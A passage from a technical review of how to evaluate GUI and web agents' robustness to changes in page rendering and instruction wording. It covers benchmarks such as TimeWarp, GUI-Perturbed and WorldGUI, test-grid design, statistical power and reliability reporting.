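*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tests how agents cope when a website changes its design. It uses an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each built in six versions that imitate different eras of the web, from plain early pages to modern ones with icons and pop-up advertisements. The 231 goals and the underlying content are the same in every version.

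The table shows success rates for one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, with four kinds of input. Text input is either the page's code or its accessibility tree, a simplified description of the page for programs such as screen readers. Marked screenshots have a numbered label on each element.

| Input | Version 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page code | 27.8% | 23.3% | 22.6% | 24.6% | 20.4% | 27.2% |
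| Accessibility tree | 20.7% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 27.5% | 19.4% | 23.9% |
| Marked screenshot | 2.6% | 4.5% | 7.8% | 21.4% | 14.2% | 21.0% |
| Plain screenshot | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

With marked screenshots, the same model achieved the same goals eight times as often on version 4 as on version 1. With text, its success rate varied by only 7 to 8 points. People scored 97.1% on every version, so the old designs did not make the goals impossible.

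The versions differ in more than appearance. Some old pages put the search box at the bottom and have no table of contents, so an agent may need a different sequence of steps. But the model faced the same sequences with text input and performed about equally well on all six versions, so the visual presentation is the most likely cause of the larger spread. The labels may also work less well on old pages.

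The model selected elements by numbered label instead of giving coordinates, so its failures don't show that it clicked inaccurately. It may have failed to read the page or to recognise which element it needed. With plain screenshots, the model almost never succeeded on any version, so those results provide no useful evidence about robustness.

Agents that read text instead of screenshots can also become too dependent on one design. Ishmam and Marino trained the text-only model Qwen3-4B on successful runs from version 1 alone. It then scored 23.0% on version 1, but its score on version 5 fell from 18.8% before training to 9.7%. Training on the first five versions instead raised its score on the unseen sixth from 23.0% to 29.7%.

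All the models in this experiment were small, and even the best results were low. Frontier agents might show a much smaller spread.

### Unexpected screens and unusual starting points

Two earlier benchmarks separate planning from grounding more clearly. *GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song et al., 2025) contains 5,318 tasks recorded on websites and desktop software. In 200 of them, something goes wrong: an action fails, a login page, CAPTCHA, advertisement or cookie notice appears, the page doesn't finish loading, or the network connection drops. The agent may have to wait or ask a person for help.

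UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 21.6% of normal tasks and 4.7% of abnormal ones. Its accuracy in locating elements barely changed, from 62.3% to 61.8%, but its accuracy in choosing actions fell from 35.4% to 28.9%. The model's additional failures therefore seem to come from choosing the wrong response to the abnormality. In one case, an unexpected login page appeared and the model kept clicking to try to return to the original site.

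The result for CogAgent-9B is less clear because both measures fell between the normal and abnormal tasks. Task success fell from 14.4% to 2.1%, and location accuracy fell from 54.3% to 44.4%. The two sets contain different tasks, so neither comparison is matched. Yang, Song and colleagues also used recorded screenshots with one correct path, so a sensible alternative step counts as a failure.

The general-purpose models in the same test located fewer than 8% of elements, probably because of another coordinate mismatch. Qwen2.5-VL-7B located 4.8%, although it does well on ScreenSpot-v2.

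*WorldGUI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) changed how far the task had already progressed, but not the appearance of the software. It turned 111 desktop and web tasks into 500 variants in which, for example, some steps are already complete or an unrelated tab is open. If a menu is already open and the agent clicks it as planned, the menu closes and the agent may get lost.

| Agent | Default start | Altered start |
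|---|---|---|
| Agent S2 | 45% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40% | 20% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 23% | 10% |

These averages combine the published results for the five categories of software. The drops are as large as many of those in tests that alter the screen, even though the icons, layout and resolution stayed the same. A whole-task test that also changed the rendering would have to hold the starting point fixed, or researchers could mistake this kind of planning failure for a grounding failure.

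### Appearance can change what an agent chooses

Changing a page's design can also change an agent's decision, even when its clicks remain accurate. *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* had agents choose one item from a page of products, hotels or news articles. It altered the look of one item, usually the first on the page, and ran each version 50 times.

OpenAI's computer-use agent chose that item in 36.4% of trials with the original design, 49.6% when the item had an orange background, and 5.5% when the researchers moved it to a sidebar. UI-TARS-7B chose the item in 25.6% of trials with the original design and 6.0% when it was in the sidebar. On average across the agents and sites, a coloured background raised an item's share of clicks by 11.7 percentage points.

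These figures measure preference, because the agents had no named target to click. They matter for whole tasks that leave some choice to the agent, such as "find me a good hotel near the park", where two renderings of the same page may lead to different bookings even if the agent never misses a click. When a task has only one acceptable answer, a preference for large, colourful items near the top could lead the agent to the wrong one.

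### Can the planner avoid difficult instructions?

The main objection to worrying about relational instructions is that an agent writes its own instructions. A planner that can see the screen has no reason to write "the button above Email" when it can write "the Submit button". If planners nearly always name the target, poor results on relational instructions may rarely affect real work.

The few available examples support this. In *SaaS-Bench*, the agent's notes include "Click 'Elena Vasquez' display name option" and a plan to edit a bill, after which the agent clicked the "Edit Bill" button. The step descriptions in *GUI-Robust*, which a model drafted and people corrected, include "Click on the 'Account & Lists' text". All of these name the target directly. The examples are hand-picked, though, and the *SaaS-Bench* agent was writing notes to itself before choosing from a list of elements,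 not instructing a separate executor. None of the studies counted how often planners use each kind of wording.

When a table contains several identical buttons, naming the button doesn't identify which one to click. The instruction has to relate the target to another element, and failing one such step can make the whole task fail. In GUI-Perturbed, GTA1-7B's accuracy drops from 92.8% to 65.8% when instructions are relational. If one click in 20 needed a relational instruction, the model's average accuracy per click would fall by only 1.4 points. But if it couldn't recover from a wrong click, its chance of completing all 20 would fall by 29%. For UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the same step would cut the chance of completion by 62%.

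The studies also don't show how many task failures come from misclicks. Even *GUI-Robust*, which measures location accuracy separately, can't show this, because a click on the wrong element may follow from a wrong decision about what to do next.

Replacing only the executor gives a more direct estimate of the benefit of better grounding, because the planner stays the same. OSWorld tests of JEDI and BiGrounder-4B suggest that the benefit depends on how bad the original grounding was. JEDI helped a great deal because GPT-4o could hardly locate anything by itself. BiGrounder-4B replaced a competent grounding model and added less than 3 points. Better grounding might still add more, since BiGrounder-4B misses many targets and nobody has run the same tasks with an executor that never misses.

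## How to build an evaluation that exposes these failures

A team can expose these failures by testing each target with several instructions and renderings, then counting the targets the model hits every time. The hard parts are choosing conditions that match the agent's work, making every instruction fair, and collecting enough targets. Detecting a 3-point drop takes about 1,300 targets, more than three times as many as GUI-Perturbed has.

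### Draw targets and instructions from logs

The team first needs to know what its agent has to click. If the agent has a separate planner, the team can randomly sample logged steps and save each instruction with its screenshot, zoom level and window size. Two people can then sort the instructions into types, such as direct, relational, functional and name-plus-position.

If about 10% of instructions are relational, a sample of only 400 steps is enough to estimate that share to within about 3 percentage points. Even for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which had the widest accuracy gap between direct and relational instructions, a 3-point error in the share would change the estimated accuracy by less than 2 points.

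The sample should include failed runs, because a log of successes leaves out many of the instructions that led to failures. Rare controls where a mistake can do serious harm, such as "Delete" and "Pay now", need extra items, which the team can weight less when it calculates the average.

If an agent uses one model for both planning and grounding, its logs may contain no instructions. The team can still take targets and screens from the logs, but people will have to write the instructions.

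Benchmark runs with a planner also produce suitable logs. Shi and colleagues tested BiGrounder-4B on OSWorld with GPT-4o as the planner. Its scores varied little between runs (a standard deviation of 0.5 points, compared with 0.8 for the original model), and they took this as a sign that it was stable across the planner's phrasings. Three runs are too few to establish that. Sorting the planner's instructions by type and matching them with hits and misses would have given better evidence.

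### Test each target in a grid

GUI-Perturbed crosses two instruction types with four renderings, so each target appears eight times. Testing wording and rendering separately would miss how their effects combine. Zoom lowered GTA1-7B's score by 3.6 points with direct instructions but by 7.9 with relational ones.

An invented item has three instructions and four renderings. Its target is the "Export" button, just to the right of "Print" in an invoicing application.

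| Instruction | 100% zoom | 70% zoom | New design | Narrow window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Click the Export button" | Hit | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| "Save this invoice as a file" | Hit | Hit | Miss | Hit |
| "Click the button to the right of Print" | Hit | Miss | Miss | Hit |

A fixed-instruction benchmark would probably include only the top-left cell and record a hit. The full grid has nine hits in 12, so the item fails the all-correct test. If 80% of the instructions in the logs are direct, 15% functional and 5% relational, and all four renderings are equally common, the model's average success on this target is about 94%. The average is high because the model mostly fails on the rarer instructions.

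The grid should also include the original page with a thin border, as a baseline for ordinary instability.

### How GUI-DR makes the variants

Wang and colleagues built GUI-Perturbed with GUI-DR, a program they have released. "DR" stands for domain randomization, a robotics technique in which researchers vary a simulator's textures and lighting so that a robot doesn't learn to depend on one appearance.

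GUI-DR starts with a recorded step from Mind2Web, which includes the action, a description of the target, its original box and an archived copy of the page. For each rendering, the program does the following:

1. It opens the archived page in a browser controlled by Playwright, a browser-automation tool.
2. It alters the page. To restyle it, the program injects a randomly chosen visual theme, such as "neobrutalism" or "glassmorphism", and shuffles elements. For the other two renderings, it scales the page to 70% or shrinks the text.
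3. It finds the target in the altered page and records its new box.
4. It picks the nearest interactive element as the anchor and fills in the direct and relational instruction templates.
5. It captures the screenshot.

GUI-DR's published algorithm chooses the anchor after altering the page. Shuffling may put a different element nearest to the target, which could change the relational instruction along with the screen, so a flip might come from either change. A team that reuses GUI-DR should choose the anchor on the original page and keep only the renderings in which the same instruction is still true. In the invoicing example, a narrow window might push "Export" onto the next line, where it would no longer be to the right of "Print".

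### Check the instructions with people

Wang and colleagues kept a step only if all four renderings passed their manual review, so every comparison uses the same 390 targets. But this rule also removes any target with even one failed rendering, and some of those may have been hard for legitimate reasons. The reviewers accepted slightly covered targets, which could lower scores on some pages.

To check an instruction, it is better to show people only the screenshot and the instruction and ask them to click, because a reviewer who can see the target's box already knows the answer. The team could have three people try each instruction, keep it if at least two hit the target, and publish the human hit rate from before this filtering. That rate would also serve as the human baseline that GUI-Perturbed lacks.

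Checking every item is worthwhile. Jahin and Parvez had five people review 196 of the 994 items in GUI-Primitives, and a majority judged 11 (5.6%) invalid. At that rate, about 45 of the 798 unreviewed items would also be invalid.

### Add minimal pairs and absent targets

The test also needs minimal pairs, in which only the relation changes. The partner for the relational instruction above would be "Click the button to the left of Print", which might refer to "Send". In 253 of the 497 pairs in GUI-Primitives, other wording also changed, such as the verb or the quotation marks around the anchor. Using a single template for both instructions would avoid this.

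The test should also include instructions whose target is absent. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) describes three ways to write them:

- **Wrong attribute:** "Click the blue button" when the button is red.
- **Wrong state:** "Add the second product to the cart" when there is only one product.
- **Wrong content:** a request for an item under $500 when the only one costs $842.03.

The team should score these types separately, because a user who calls a red button blue may still want the agent to click it, but no click can fulfill a request to add a product that isn't there.

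A model that always declines would get a perfect score on absent targets, so the team also needs to report how often the model declines when the target is present. *MEGA-GUI* reports both rates for OSWorld-G. OSWorld-G has only 54 items with absent targets, so a refusal rate of 50% on them has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. A new test should include more of these items.

Targets that exist but aren't visible need a test with several steps. In *IGG* (2026), the model can scroll, wait or drag away a covering window before it clicks the target. *IGG* accepts only a click on the annotated element, so it would still reject a click on another element that did the same thing. Where the team can safely execute clicks, it should score them by outcome.

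### Separate finding from choosing

The grid can show why a relational instruction failed. If the model hits both "Export" and "Send" by name but misses "the button to the right of Print", it can locate both buttons but has trouble following the description. The team can then put numbered marks on the buttons and ask for the number of the button to the right of Print. A correct answer suggests the model can apply the relation but has trouble using it to find the candidate buttons. A wrong answer suggests it can't apply the relation or can't use the marks.

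The team should mark every button in the toolbar, not just two, because a guess among ten marks would be right only a tenth of the time.

Systems that propose several points before clicking should save all of them. *GroundCascade* (2026) reports 232 errors on ScreenSpot-Pro for a system that calls a second model on some items. Its counts imply that in 48 of these errors (21%), the system had produced a correct point but returned a wrong one. Another 117 errors came from items on which the system accepted the first model's answer. In 72 of those, the model clicked the wrong place even though the target was entirely inside the crop it had examined.

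In a web page example from *MHVF*, the search found the correct "Report Fraud or Scam" link, but the system selected a heading instead. A wider search wouldn't fix that error.

### Report three rates with honest intervals

As before, h(e, i, r) is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. Let w(i, r) be the share of real use that each combination of instruction type and rendering represents. For N targets, the three main results are

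$$\text{average} = \sum_{i,r} w(i,r)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_e h(e,i,r)$$

$$\text{worst condition} = \min_{i,r}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_e h(e,i,r) \qquad\quad \text{all-correct} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_e \prod_{i,r} h(e,i,r)$$

The all-correct rate falls as the grid grows. A model with an independent 95% chance of a hit in each cell would hit every cell 81% of the time on a four-cell grid and 54% of the time on a 12-cell grid. All-correct rates are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same grid.

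The worst-condition rate tends to be too low because it is the lowest of several noisy results. If a model's true accuracy were 80% in all 12 conditions, and each condition had 400 independent targets, the lowest measured rate would average about 77%. The team can avoid this bias by identifying the worst condition on half the targets and measuring accuracy in that condition on the other half.

Repeated tests of one target also don't count as independent evidence. Testing 400 targets in 12 cells each gives 4,800 results. If results for the same target have a correlation of 0.5, those 4,800 provide only as much information as about 740 independent results, and the margin of error for a 75% average grows from 1.2 points to 3.1. To calculate an interval, the team can repeatedly draw random samples of targets, keeping each target's 12 results together. If several targets come from one page, it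 should draw whole pages instead.

An overall average can also hide that models are good at different tasks. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends checking whether an apparent difference between agents depends on the task.

### How many targets the test needs

The number of pairs that McNemar's test needs depends on the flip rate ψ and the net change δ that the team wants to detect. A standard approximation is

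$$n = \frac{\left(z_{1-\alpha/2}\sqrt{\psi} + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{\psi-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

where α is the significance level and 1 − β is the power, or the chance of detecting a change of that size. For a 5% level and 80% power, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. If 15% of pairs flip and the true drop is 3 points,

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.15} + 0.84\sqrt{0.15-0.0009}\right)^2}{0.0009} \approx 1{,}300$$

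More flips mean more noise, so the required number rises with the flip rate.

| Net drop to detect | 10% of pairs flip | 15% flip | 20% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,960 | 2,940 | 3,920 |
| 3 points | 870 | 1,300 | 1,740 |
| 5 points | 310 | 470 | 630 |

With GUI-Perturbed's 390 pairs and a 15% flip rate, a single comparison has about a one-in-three chance of detecting a 3-point drop. It reaches 80% power only for drops of about 5.5 points or more. The benchmark's zoom results are convincing because the changes in accuracy were large and mostly drops. Its null results for restyling and smaller text are weak evidence that those changes do no harm. For example, a measured drop of 1 point would have a 95% interval from a gain of about 3 points to a loss of about 5.

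Pooling the 12 comparisons gives 4,680 pairs, but these pairs reuse the same 390 targets and three closely related models, so they provide much less information than 4,680 separate targets would.

A team that takes several targets from each page needs more pairs. With five targets per page and a correlation of 0.1 between their flips, the number required rises from 1,300 to about 1,800. The team should also correct for the number of comparisons, as Jahin and Parvez do, because twelve independent tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false positive.

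### Reading a training run with the grid

The grid can also show how training affects a model. Wang and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on altered pages using rank-8 LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small added set. The table shows average accuracy on unaltered pages.

| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.3% |
| 6,500 altered examples (three different mixes) | 63.1% for each |
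| 25,000 altered examples, one pass | 62.9% |
| 25,000 ordinary GUI examples, one pass | 62.9% |
| 25,000 altered examples, three passes | 61.4% |

None of the training runs helped. Wang and colleagues conclude that more data made the model worse, but most of the loss appeared only with three passes over the data, so repetition may have mattered more than the number of examples. The runs with 6,500 examples show no clear harm, because the 0.2-point loss is smaller than the variation in the untrained model's own score, which was 63.0% in another of the paper's tables.

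They also report that the altered data caused larger losses on the kinds of change it contained, but their flip counts don't support this. Zoom turned 170 hits into misses and 85 misses into hits after one pass on altered data, compared with 169 and 82 after one pass on ordinary data. The counts for restyling and smaller text are just as close.

The run with three passes shows why the grid is useful. On ScreenSpot-v2, the model lost about 6 points on desktop items. That benchmark can break down the loss by platform and element type, but not by zoom or kind of instruction. On GUI-Perturbed's zoomed pages, the model's score fell from 85.3% to 77.2% with direct instructions, and from 34.3% to 29.8% with relational instructions and written reasoning.

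Training seems to have harmed the model's handling of direct instructions in general, rather than making it more sensitive to zoom. With direct instructions, the gap between original and zoomed pages hardly changed, from 5.6 points to 5.9, so the model must have lost about as much accuracy on the original pages as on the zoomed ones. Average accuracy across all the zoomed conditions fell by only about 2 points, so some of the other zoomed results improved.

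Wang and colleagues also tested only one small training recipe. Five-eighths of the 25,000 examples were restyled pages and only one-eighth were zoomed, although zoom hurt performance the most. They used another model to filter the examples, and if that model was weak on relational instructions, it may have removed the examples that would have helped UI-TARS most.

### Is the extra work worth it?

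Building this evaluation mainly takes people's time. For 1,300 targets with three instructions each, three people spending 30 seconds per instruction would need a combined 100 hours or so to check one rendering, or 390 hours to check all four. This is a realistic amount of work for a benchmark, since OSWorld-G's 564 items took about 280 hours at half an hour each. It may be too much for a small team testing one agent, but such a team could still detect a 5-point drop with 470 targets if the flip rate is 15%.

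Grounding may also not be the best place to spend that time. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 recorded failures from five whole-task benchmarks and judged 122 to be genuine failures by the agent. The earliest decisive error was a grounding error in 9 of these (7%) and a planning error in 43. In another 36, the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect.

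This is the closest anyone has come to counting failures that begin with a missed click, and it suggests that many teams should work on planning and error recovery first. The 7% may be too low, because an agent that misses a button and keeps clicking the same empty spot could be counted as a repeated-action failure instead. Two AI judges agreed only moderately on the causes. But even if the true share were twice as high, grounding would still account for far fewer failures than planning.

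**Artificial screens.** The team can leave unrealistic pages out of the average and use them only to diagnose problems. The main results should use zoom levels, window sizes and designs from the team's logs. Dong and colleagues also recommend adding realistic disturbances, such as network lag and small layout shifts, with a fixed random seed so that every model is tested on the same ones.

Once a test is public, developers can train on its variations. GUI-DR's fixed templates would be especially easy to learn. Dong and colleagues suggest generating new tasks with different file names, layouts and data, and replacing old tasks on a schedule. New examples alone won't stop a model from learning a template, so evaluators should also keep some types of instruction and rendering entirely private. Keeping a fixed set of items, or rerunning older models, would make results comparable over time.

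Making a fixed benchmark harder helps to rank strong models, but it can still favour the wrong model for a particular job. On ScreenSpot-Pro, UI-TARS-1.5-7B scores 42.0% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 27.6%, yet Qwen is better at relational instructions. A fixed benchmark with spatial items, such as UI-Vision, could reveal UI-TARS's weakness, but not inconsistency across wordings or renderings.

### Standard ways to report reliability

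Several groups are working on standard reports for agents in general. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines 12 measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. It reports that, across 15 models tested on two benchmarks, large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes similar results for each of these four dimensions.

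Two of the measures could be used for grounding. If p̂ₜ is the success rate on task t over repeated runs, outcome consistency over T tasks is

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (2\hat{p}_t-1)^2$$

The score equals 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails on each task. Model X, the 90% model described earlier that always hits the same targets, would score 1. Model Y, the 90% model that sometimes misses each target, would score 0.64 over many runs. With only five runs, its expected score is 0.71, so using few runs makes a model look more consistent than it is.

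The measure of robustness is the ratio of accuracy under changed conditions to ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1. For the restyled pages in GUI-Perturbed, the pooled ratio is 0.98 even though many outcomes flip between correct and incorrect, so a report on grounding should also give the flip rate.

Sediqin and colleagues propose leaving the benchmark score unchanged and reporting the results of four checks beside it, including stability over five runs. They don't average the checks, because a good result on one can't make up for a failure on another. Only 19 of the 84 passes they examined cleared all four.

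MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has drafted a series of maturity levels that begins with "research grade". It intends each higher level to mean both a more reliable system and more reliable information about that system.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed proposal, a record for a particular deployment rather than for a model. The record specifies where the agent may operate, what it may do, which controls contain it and the minimum performance levels. It also includes the source of the evidence, an expiry date and the changes that would invalidate its claims. An institution can start with its own evidence, then test the agent in its own environment, and later have an independent assessor repeat the tests.

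This is a working draft, but its format would suit grounding. A company could state, for example, that its agent hits at least 98% of named controls in its invoicing software at zoom levels from 80% to 125%, with an all-correct rate of at least 90%. If the company changed the model or the software's design, the claim would lapse and it would have to run the grid again.
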